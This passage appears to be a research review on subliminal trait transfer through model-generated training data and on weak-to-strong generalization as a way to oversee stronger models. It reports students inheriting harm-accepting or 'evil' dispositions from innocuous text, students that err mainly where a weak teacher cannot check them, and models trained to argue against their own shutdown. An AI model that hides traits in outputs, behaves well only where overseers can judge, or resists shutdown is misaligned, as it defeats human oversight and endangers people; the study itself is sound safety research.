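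Patterns that a person could spot in the numbers mattered less. A teacher told to love lions wrote more numbers above 700 than a neutral teacher, and one told to love mice wrote fewer. Across 28 animals, this tendency correlated with the animal's weight and speed. But when Kim and Choi selected answers so that a raven teacher and a snail teacher had the same average first digit, the measured transfer was as strong as before. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions a competing explanation, token entanglement, which ties a trait to particular tokens that become more likely along with it. The two explanations may be compatible, since entanglement could be one reason the teachers diverge where they do.

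### Harm avoidance in correct science answers

Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens also carry a trait between model families through ordinary text. They started with 16,364 questions and kept the 6,943 that every version of their stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, answered correctly at least once, so all the students saw the same questions.

In one test scenario, an AI system that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times, but with a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and dangers, but the harm-accepting teacher's student noted that other companies had accepted the risk and chose the faster routes, while the harm-avoiding teacher's student kept the safe ones.

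Across three training runs with different random seeds, the gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students averaged 23.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite-4.1-8B. The largest gaps were 27.7 and 23.5 points, respectively.

The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of positions, or roughly eleven per answer. None of either teacher's forty most frequent tokens at these positions related to harm or safety. Most were everyday words, punctuation and formatting symbols. Tang and Yen trained some new students with these positions masked and others with the same number of random positions masked. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points.

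| Student | No masking | Random tokens masked | Divergence tokens masked | No masking, range of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 18.7–27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 16.7–23.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens removed 64% of the gap for Granite and 28% for Qwen, relative to random masking. The Granite result is convincing because the remaining gap, 9.5 points, is well below the gap in any unmasked run. Qwen's remaining gap, 19.6 points, is within the range of the unmasked runs, so that reduction could be due to chance. Masking did not significantly affect accuracy on held-out questions.

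Part of the gap survived in both students, possibly because the definition counts only positions where the teachers' top choices differ. If one teacher assigns a word 60% probability and the other assigns it 80%, the position doesn't count, even though the word will appear more often in the second teacher's text.

Some of the divergence may also be left over from the teachers' artificial training, in which case an off-the-shelf teacher would not have it. "Spread", "round" and "how" were often divergence tokens for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" often were for the harm-avoiding one. All six words occur in the short continuations that Tang and Yen used to train that teacher, such as "round the risk down" and "hold the change".

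With the Mistral teachers, whose influence was weaker, the gap was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. Ministral inherited less from these teachers than Qwen did, even though Mistral also developed Ministral, so how closely the models are related can't be the main factor here.

Refusals again showed no consistent pattern. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before training and with 20.5% to 22.0% afterwards, whichever version of Qwen3-32B had taught it. The Ministral student taught by the harm-accepting teacher complied with 39.0%, compared with 29.5% for the one taught by the harm-avoiding teacher. The two Granite students' compliance rates were within two percentage points of each other.

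### Paraphrase and later safety training

Tang and Yen also had each untrained student model paraphrase the teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's text still avoided harm more often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's text. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the text, 63% to 66% of the words taken from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of words chosen at random.

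The models that paraphrased the teachers' answers also affected the students. Ministral-8B avoids harm in only 14% of scenarios. When it paraphrased the answers, the Qwen2.5-7B students of all three teachers ended 10 to 27 points lower in harm avoidance than Qwen2.5-7B was before fine-tuning.

The signal in number lists is more fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. According to the paper, the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it turns a bias into numbers, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from them. A trait that survives paraphrase and reaches an unrelated model is probably carried by something closer to the text's meaning or manner.

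Later safety training reduced the inherited difference but didn't remove it. Tang and Yen trained the students on 5,000 general safety examples using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students rose from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen and from 28.1% to 65.5% for Granite. It also rose in the unmodified teacher's students, to 52.1% for Qwen and 72.5% for Granite. The difference between the two teachers' students shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite.

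Ordinary SFT on responses to the same safety prompts backfired, lowering every student's harm avoidance below 8% and raising its compliance with harmful requests to 60% or more. Changing the data before training worked better, which agrees with the earlier results on replacing examples. When the unmodified teacher wrote half of the answers, the Qwen student avoided harm about as often as one trained only on that teacher's answers, while the Granite student needed three quarters of the answers to come from that teacher.

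### Inferring a character from the text

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, so it has to infer from the words so far who is likely to be writing. Fine-tuning might use the same ability. If the training responses sound like a certain kind of assistant, the student can predict them better by becoming that kind of assistant, and it may pick up that assistant's other habits too.

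Faint evidence is enough if there is plenty of it. For two characters $A$ and $B$ and independent responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the odds that $A$ is the writer are

$$\frac{P(A \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(B \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i \mid A)}{P(y_i \mid B)}$$

Suppose a careful character $B$ is nine times as likely as a careless character $A$ at the start, and every response is 1% more probable coming from $A$. One response hardly changes the odds, but 500 responses multiply them by about 145 in favour of $A$, making $A$ the more likely writer by 16 to 1. The student doesn't explicitly calculate these odds, but a shift towards $A$ would slightly lower its loss on every response.

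*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a model takes on traits from characters who are not AI systems. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 short stories, written by Kimi-K2, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

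In another experiment, the stories conveyed an adviser's feelings about spreadsheets only through posture, gesture and metaphor, while the advice stayed helpful. Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time after fine-tuning on stories in which the adviser seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories that implied dislike. Two judge models had screened out stories that stated a preference openly, so Kimi-K2.6 probably inferred the preference rather than copying it from an explicit statement.

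The model was also more likely to adopt a habit from characters who resembled it. In some stories, helpful advisers talked about bees when told not to do something. In others, dismissive advisers talked about crows in the same situation. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of its replies and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the pattern. If the model were simply copying word sequences, its manner would not affect the results in this way.

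Kimi-K2 wrote or narrated the stories. Kimi-K2.6 is a later version and presumably stronger, though the paper gives no scores. A stronger model can therefore apparently take on a character from a weaker model's text. But these stories depicted the behaviour or hinted at it, while Tang and Yen's science answers did neither. The experiments make it plausible that Tang and Yen's result came from the model inferring a character, but they don't confirm it.

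If different models represent such traits in similar ways, a trait learned on one topic should spread to other topics to a similar degree in each model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found roughly this in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They trained each model on unsafe or excessively flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed the relationship

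$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of topics. With invented values of −0.5 and 0.7, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of questions in the other field, and one at 84% would reach 58%.

The line was largely the same for all five models. A line fitted to four of them explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. Among the exceptions, unsafe medical advice rose much more slowly in OLMo than in the other models when the training text was about extreme sports. How far a trait spreads seems to depend more on the trait and the topics than on the student, at least within this range of sizes. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare teachers,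 so their result concerns what happens once a student has begun to learn a trait, not whether it will learn one from a particular model's text.

### More text makes a trait clearer

If a trait leaves only a faint trace in each response, a student should learn it better from more responses. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number-list experiment with up to 100,000 examples, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. They tested 16 animals, one per teacher. With 1,000 lists, the student's preference rose most for its teacher's animal in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000 lists, this happened in 14.

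Students trained on small datasets often picked up a trait close to the teacher's instead. If the teacher preferred tigers, the student might come to prefer lions, and if the teacher preferred dolphins, the student might come to prefer whales. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* also found clusters of related traits like these, including among colours. The strength of the trait depended on the number of different lists as well as the amount of training. When Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 60,000 rows but filled it by repeating fewer lists, the trait was weaker.

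Harmful dispositions followed the same trend. The team instructed a teacher model to be evil and had it write only lists of numbers. Students trained on 10,000 lists gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of 300 questions, and those trained on 40,000 did so for 33.7%, compared with 2.0% for a control. The students remained about as likely to begin a reply to a harmful request with a refusal, consistent with Tang and Yen's experiment, where behavior changed but refusals stayed much the same.

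A capability also seemed to pass through number lists. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K word problems and solutions, had it continue number lists, and trained copies of the original model on those lists alone. The students' scores on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems rose with the number of lists. They rose much less when the teacher had learned from solutions with random numbers or solutions to the wrong questions. Dong and colleagues warn against treating this as purely a transfer of reasoning, because the students may have learned how the teacher formats answers.

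Larger datasets even carried a trait between model families. The team instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as one of five models, including Claude and GPT, and trained a Gemma student on its number lists. Each identity became the student's top-ranked answer after between 20,000 and 100,000 lists. Preferences for animals and plants also passed between families, but more weakly and erratically. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models also becomes possible when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Matched starting weights therefore make subliminal learning much easier but are not necessary.

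Dong and colleagues' results also complicate two earlier findings. Training all the weights did pass on a trait when the text consisted of ordinary answers instead of numbers. Masking the first divergence token in each list removed 45% of the effect with 10,000 lists but only 16% with 60,000. The remaining effect could still come from later divergence tokens, which were not masked. But a developer who masks a few obvious positions may get less protection as the dataset grows.

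### Do these mechanisms favour dispositions?

The theorem covers both dispositions and capabilities, because the teacher's step can strengthen either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) confirms that a new capability can pass in this way between models with the same base. The teacher was trained on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill the original model can't have had. Its students acquired some of this skill from unrelated text, from which the team had filtered out every cue to the task.

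Divergence tokens give broad traits an advantage, whatever their type. The evidence that a text of $N$ tokens offers about a trait is roughly

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_{\text{trait}}(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,q_{\text{neutral}}(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)$$

where the $q$s are the next-token probabilities of a teacher with the trait and one without it, and $c_t$ is the text so far. In Tang and Yen's data, the two teachers' top choices differed at about 75,000 positions. An isolated fact might change a handful, and a triggered refusal changes almost none unless the trigger appears. A habit of working step by step would change a great many, although it is closer to a capability.

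When a student model infers what kind of character wrote its training text, it picks up dispositions more readily than knowledge, but only if the teacher is the stronger model. A student that infers a careful writer can usually start acting carefully at once, because it already knows how. If it infers an expert in tax law, it can adopt the expert's manner but not the expert's knowledge. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 similarly picked up its manner without its knowledge.

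This limit disappears with a weaker teacher, because a strong student already has every ability it needs to write like a careful but mediocre assistant. The process that passes on the care could therefore pass on the mediocrity too. Much of the lost skill might be recoverable, as it was for students that lost mathematics after training on everyday chat. But none of these mechanisms predicts that a stronger student will adopt a weak teacher's values without also adopting the teacher's level of skill. Testing this would require weak teachers that differ in one broad disposition or one broad capability, with about the same number of divergence tokens in each case, and a student from another model family that outscores them all.

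## Whether a weaker model's judgements can teach values to a stronger one

One proposal for controlling very capable models depends on a stronger model adopting a weaker model's values without its mistakes. A developer would have a small model whose conduct people have studied closely judge cases, for instance by marking an answer as acceptable or picking the better of two replies. The developer would then train a stronger model on these judgements, hoping that it learns the standard behind them and applies it with greater skill.

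A judgement is usually a single label, so it contains much less of the teacher's tone and way of reasoning than a page of text does. But labels can be wrong, and the student's training data doesn't show which ones are.

### Students that outscore their teachers

The best-known test of the idea, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), used a small model to stand in for people as the weak teacher. If future models write code too complicated for anyone to check, human feedback on that code will contain many errors, and the team wanted to know what a model would learn from such feedback.

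The OpenAI team fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. It then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, it fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called the result the strong ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. None had any assistant training.

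Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher. The transfer ratio is scored in the opposite direction, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly has a transfer ratio of 1 and a PGR of 0.

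In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), GPT-2 judged whether answers to science questions were correct and was right 64.7% of the time. Qwen-14B reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7), or 0.46.

Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outscores its weak teacher in this way. Burns and colleagues saw it in almost every setting they tested. On 22 language tasks, ranging from sentiment to ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers human raters had preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

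That contrast is discouraging, because predicting preferences is the task closest to learning someone's values. Burns and colleagues left the reason open. Perhaps pretraining gives a model a clear idea of what makes a film review positive, but only a vague idea of what one company's raters like. Consistent with this, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 points when the team first trained the models on the conversations themselves, without saying which answers people had preferred. Some of the 22 tasks concerned ethics, however, so the distinction isn't simply between facts and values.

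Some preferences are also easier to learn than others. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained larger GPT-2 and Qwen models on smaller models' labels. The larger models matched the reference labels 93% to 97% of the time on a harmlessness dataset, but only 66% to 71% of the time on a helpfulness one. The two datasets have different origins, so harmlessness may not be the simpler value.

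Better training methods have since narrowed the gap on preferences, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base which chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, which may have inflated the result. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

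### Why disagreement helps

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Two models have complementary knowledge when each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

Theorists have since tied the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. They call the average distance between the two models' answers the misfit, and the typical result has the form

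$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{Misfit} + \epsilon$$

where each error is an average distance from the correct answers and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. The student is sure to beat its teacher when the misfit is larger than the remainder.

Suppose a model answers two questions with a number each, and both correct answers are 0. The teacher answers (3, 4), so its squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Because of its pretraining, the student can only answer 0 to the second question, so the closest it can get to the teacher is (3, 0). The misfit, its squared distance from the teacher's answers, is then 16, and its own squared error is 25 − 16 = 9. The student has learned the teacher's error on the first question but couldn't reproduce the one on the second.

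This is Pythagoras's theorem, and the early proofs, beginning with Charikar and colleagues in 2024, use a more general version of it. The proofs assume that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a blend of any two members also belongs to the set. They typically also assume that the set contains the correct answers. Training must also bring the student close to the member nearest to the teacher. Neural network classifiers usually violate the convexity assumption.

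Xu and colleagues prove a version that needs neither convexity nor a student capable of representing the correct answers. In exchange, the result holds on average over many random training runs of both models, and not for every single pair. It also gives the remainder explicitly. For squared error,

$$\epsilon = 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - f_s\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_s - \mathbb{E}[f_w \mid f_s]\rVert^2}$$

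where $g$ stands for the correct answers, $f_s$ for the student's and $f_w$ for the teacher's. The term $\mathbb{E}[f_w \mid f_s]$ is the average answer of all the teachers that could have produced this student. The remainder disappears when the student matches that average instead of one particular teacher. It also keeps the formula from rewarding disagreement for its own sake, because a student that answers at random has a large misfit but a large remainder too.

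Xu and colleagues show that a very large student approaches the average teacher in an idealised linear model. To test averaging in real models, they fine-tuned several copies of the same small model on different data and trained students on the copies' combined labels. These students had lower loss than students of a single teacher, mainly because the copies' random errors partly cancelled out.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the teachers share. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion from a different mathematical model, in which the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's systematic bias. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their teachers but later ones succeeded, so a student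 apparently needs knowledge of its own before it can correct its teacher's errors.

### Telling a value from a mistake

All of this theory measures error against correct answers that exist independently of the teacher. But if the aim is to install the teacher's own values, the teacher's verdict is correct by definition. The teacher's error is then zero, and the student's error is the misfit, so the disagreement that produced the gain now counts entirely as error.

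The conflict is less absolute when a judgement combines a value with a belief about the facts. Let $v$ be the standard, and let $b_T(x)$ and $b_S(x)$ be what the teacher and the student believe will happen in case $x$. Then

$$\text{teacher's label} = v(b_T(x)), \qquad \text{desired verdict of the student} = v(b_S(x))$$

In the example of the robot told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a weak teacher that cares about injuries might approve the instruction because it doesn't know that the can could explode. A strong student that shares this value should refuse, even though refusing contradicts the teacher's label.

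From the label alone, however, the student can't tell whether the teacher approved because it missed the risk of an explosion or because its standard allows that risk. Training on cases simple enough for the teacher to understand fully should help, because there the two models believe the same things and any disagreement comes from the standard. Mistakes that follow a pattern are the hardest to separate from values. If a teacher always approves of confident answers, a student could reasonably conclude that confidence is what makes an answer good.

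Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though all were trained to predict the teacher's labels. But when the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. With unlimited data, the student should end up imitating the teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may underestimate the problem, because a future model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may imitate human errors much more easily than these students imitated the errors of a small network.

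Their most successful method on the language tasks lets the student trust itself. It moves the training target from the teacher's label towards the student's own verdict:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_s(x)$$

$f_w(x)$ is the teacher's probability, $\hat f_s(x)$ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is often 0.5. This method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

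Suppose the teacher gives an 80% probability that some action is unacceptable, and the student gives 30%, which rounds to 0. The target is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the student still classifies the action as acceptable. This is right if the student has relevant information that the teacher doesn't have. But if the student lacks the value that the developer wants to install, the method preserves the disposition it was meant to change.

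The agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues took self-trust further with a method that reached a PGR of 0.93. It searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates true from false, without using any labels. The teacher's labels then determine which end of the direction means "true", and training concentrates on the examples where the direction and the labels agree. This discounts whatever is unusual in the teacher's verdicts, so the method could bring out a value that the student already represents clearly, but it is badly suited to teaching one that the student doesn't have.

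Lang and colleagues used the teacher's labels more selectively. They trained the student, Qwen-14B, to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The student trained on its own answer when the estimate was above 0.8, and otherwise on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. SciQ contains science questions, while BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

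| Teacher | Task | Teacher | Student, all weak labels | Student, with self-trust term | Student, selective labels | Strong ceiling | PGR, all labels → selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 | 0.04 → 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
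| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 0.45 → 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 0.18 → 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 0.21 → 0.45 |

Selective labels gave the best result on every task. The self-trust term from Burns and colleagues was less reliable. On BoolQ, the student trained with it on GPT-2's labels scored lower than GPT-2 itself.

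The approach doesn't carry over easily to values. Lang and colleagues needed other questions with an answer key to train the student to estimate whether its own answers were right. The estimate worked across subjects from science to reading comprehension, but all of them have right answers. A model that tolerates harm may be quite confident in its judgements about values, and there is no agreed answer key to check them against.

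### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A more direct test is to give the teacher a valued property and see whether the student acquires it from the teacher's labels. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalizing Trust* with two very small models, Pythia-14M as the teacher and Pythia-410M as the student. They tested fairness, two kinds of robustness, and privacy. Fairness meant predicting high incomes equally often for men and women in census data. Robustness meant classifying text correctly after a change of style, such as a switch to Shakespearean vocabulary, or after someone had altered the text to fool the model. Privacy meant not reproducing passages from the Enron emails used in training.

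They compared three arrangements. In the first, both models trained only for accuracy. In the second, the teacher's training also included a penalty or procedure that promoted the property, and the student then trained on the teacher's labels without it. In the third, both models' training included the penalty or procedure.

Pawelczyk and colleagues counted a success only when the student surpassed its teacher. When only the teacher received special training, the student surpassed it only in handling changes of style, classifying 75% of the texts correctly compared with the teacher's 72%. When both models received special training, the student also surpassed the teacher in fairness and in resistance to deliberate alterations. For those two properties, the training lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and it reduced unfairness by up to 60%.

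A student that matches a fair teacher has learned the value it was meant to learn, so it doesn't need to surpass the teacher. The most informative results are then those where only the teacher had special training, and they look better by this standard. The fair teacher's student was fairer than the ordinary teacher's student, although it had no special training for fairness itself. Resistance to alterations improved in the same way. The results were stronger when both models had special training, but these are less relevant because they may come from the student's own training. A comparison with a specially trained student of an ordinary teacher would have shown whether they did.

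The teacher's privacy protection did not pass to its student. After special training, an attacker could extract 14% of the private text from the teacher, down from 18%. The specially trained teacher's student leaked 44%, compared with 45% for the ordinary teacher's student. When the student also received the special training, it still leaked 26%.

The teacher's protection covered the emails it had trained on, and the student trained on different ones. Larger models also tend to memorise more. A fair teacher labels men and women differently from an unfair one, but whether a teacher memorises its training data does not affect its labels. A student can learn a value from judgements only if the value affects them, much as students could not learn a triggered refusal from text in which the trigger never appeared.

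### What the teacher learned, without the teacher

A weak teacher can supply whole responses as well as judgements. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses such responses, and it first shows how ordinary training on them harms the student. The teachers were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, and the students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. All four had already been trained as assistants, and the study further trained each teacher on preferences between chat replies. The table shows the students' average win rates on two chat benchmarks.

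| Text the student trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Teacher's, before its preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Teacher's, after its preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive text | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive text, then preference training for the student | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Before preference training, the Qwen teacher scored 22.8. Its student fell from 35.2 to 23.4, a transfer ratio of 0.95, so the stronger model lost nearly all of its lead over the teacher. The Llama student ended well below its teacher's 21.8. Plain training on weak text also lowered the Qwen student's scores by 4.3 points on MMLU and 5.2 on GSM8K, and the Llama student's by 4.7 and 4.2.

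The contrastive method tries to isolate what the preference training taught the teacher. Like the method that Lu and colleagues used to reduce toxicity, it compares two versions of one model and rules out improbable tokens. Its score for each possible next token $y$ is

$$s(y) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y) - (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{before}}(y)$$

where the two probabilities come from the teacher after and before that training. Suppose the trained teacher gives one word a probability of 40% and another 30%, while the earlier version gave them 50% and 10%. The trained teacher alone would favour the first word. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the scores are −0.57 and −0.05, so the method favours the second, whose probability the training had tripled. Habits that the teacher had all along largely cancel out.

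Students trained on this text improved a great deal and kept their skill. After the full method, neither student's MMLU or GSM8K score differed from its original score by more than 0.4 points. This is among the most encouraging results for the proposal, because a small model's preferences changed a larger model without reducing its skill. But the preferences were about what makes a good chat reply, and the Qwen teacher was no longer the weaker model on that measure. Preference training had raised its score to 37.8, above the student's 35.2. The method also requires a copy of the teacher from before it learned the value.

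Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, also work with the change in the teacher, but they leave the final say to an automatic checker. The student writes its own solutions, and a program checks the answers. Let $g$ be the adjustment to the student's token scores that the checker's verdict calls for, and $d$ the direction in which the teacher's own reinforcement learning changed its preferences, scaled to length 1. The student then follows

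$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = (1, 0)$, an adjustment of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), so the student moves faster in the teacher's direction. But one of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1), so the student moves away from the teacher faster. The teacher determines only which dimension is amplified, and the checker determines the direction of movement along it.

In mathematics, the teacher was a Qwen3-4B model with extra reinforcement learning, and the student was Qwen3-8B. The teacher averaged 38.7 on four tests and the student 26.0, so the teacher, though smaller, was stronger at the start. The students' scores, averaged over five points during training, were 39.4 when they were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, 39.4 with reinforcement learning alone, and 51.9 with the new method.

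Park and colleagues also compared writing style, using 101 features such as connectives and punctuation. The student that matched the teacher's probabilities ended up closer to the teacher's style in all five categories of features, and its score levelled off near the teacher's. The student trained with the new method scored far higher than the teacher, but its style stayed closer to that of a student that had learned from the checker alone.

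If the checker scores two responses equally, $g$ is zero and the teacher has no influence. This method can therefore pass on a value only if the checker already rewards it, in which case the developer needs the teacher less.

### Good conduct where the teacher can judge

A student might also learn to satisfy its teacher only on cases that the teacher understands. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. Their students learned to be harmless from a weak teacher while a second goal, such as helpfulness, conflicted with harmlessness. The second goal made each student misjudge some cases that it would otherwise have got right. The deception score is the share of these errors on cases where the student knows the answer and the teacher doesn't. A model "knows" an answer if its confidence is above a threshold.

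Yang and colleagues found such errors in almost all of their experiments, which used models from the GPT-2, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The score rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. If the pattern holds for more capable models, a student could look well behaved to its teacher while making its worst errors where the teacher can't detect them.

The "deception" score measures where a student's errors fall, not why they occur, so a high score doesn't establish that the student is hiding anything. If 30% of the cases a student used to get right lie in the area that only the student understands, errors scattered at random would give a score of 30%. A stronger student understands more cases that the teacher doesn't, so this baseline also rises as the gap between them widens. The teacher's labels are also less certain in that area, often close to 50%, so a slight pull from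 another goal can reverse the student's answer there.

A partial remedy is to have the weak teacher train a model of intermediate strength, which then trains the strong one. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the problem but left much of it. Burns and colleagues had tried the same approach for a different purpose. It improved their students' chess, helped only a little on language tasks and did not help them predict human preferences.

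If the student follows a competing goal wherever the teacher is unsure, whether or not it intends to, the teacher's approval is weak evidence of how the student behaves on hard cases. A developer would need better judges, such as human experts, to check a sample of those cases and find errors that more labels from the same teacher could not reveal.

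## Keeping both the installed value and the student's skill

A developer who teaches a strong model a new value wants the model to keep its skill and the value to survive later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested for both. The text that installed a value most strongly also reduced the student's skill the most, and later training that restored the skill eroded the value. Mixing the student's own answers into the training data from the start avoided most of the damage.

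### Who writes the reasons

de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to show either concern for animals, including fish and insects, or self-preservation, meaning that it argues against being shut down or replaced. GPT-4.1 first answered a set of questions in line with written principles. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B itself rewrote the answers to bring out the reasons. On whether to kill a harmless spider, for instance, GPT-4.1's rewrite advised moving it outside because spiders may well have experiences that matter morally. The questions and first drafts stayed the same, so the students' training data differed only in who did the rewriting.

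GPT-4.1's rewrites installed both traits more strongly than the student's own rewrites did, but preserved less of its skill. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, answered 73% to 74% of GPQA's science questions correctly before training. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% with the animal text and 68.9% with the self-preservation text. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or by Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, lowered its score to between 57.1% and 60.4%. With rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, it scored 67.5% and 69.4%, no worse than with its own.

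The damage therefore didn't depend on how capable the teacher was. It was greater when the student assigned lower probability to the teacher's text. This fits the explanation in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* that a student loses skill by adopting a reasoning style it uses badly. But this is a correlation across a few teachers, and it was weak in the earlier experiments on everyday chat, perhaps because the texts there also differed in content.

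If the loss of skill depends on how close the teacher is to the student, a weak teacher from the student's own family might reduce the student's skill only a little, while one from another family might reduce it as much as Sonnet 5 did. But few of the advice questions had right or wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how a weak teacher's factual errors would affect the student.

A teacher close to the student may also install the value less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, the student's concern for animals averaged 2.03 with GPT-4.1's rewrites and 1.65 with Qwen3.6-27B's. The student's own rewrites have so far shown a skill advantage only on GPQA. When de la Fuente and Conmy tested the animal-welfare students on 400 questions each from MMLU and MATH, they found no clear difference on MMLU and a similar loss for both kinds of rewrite on MATH.

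### Why the training text gives reasons at all

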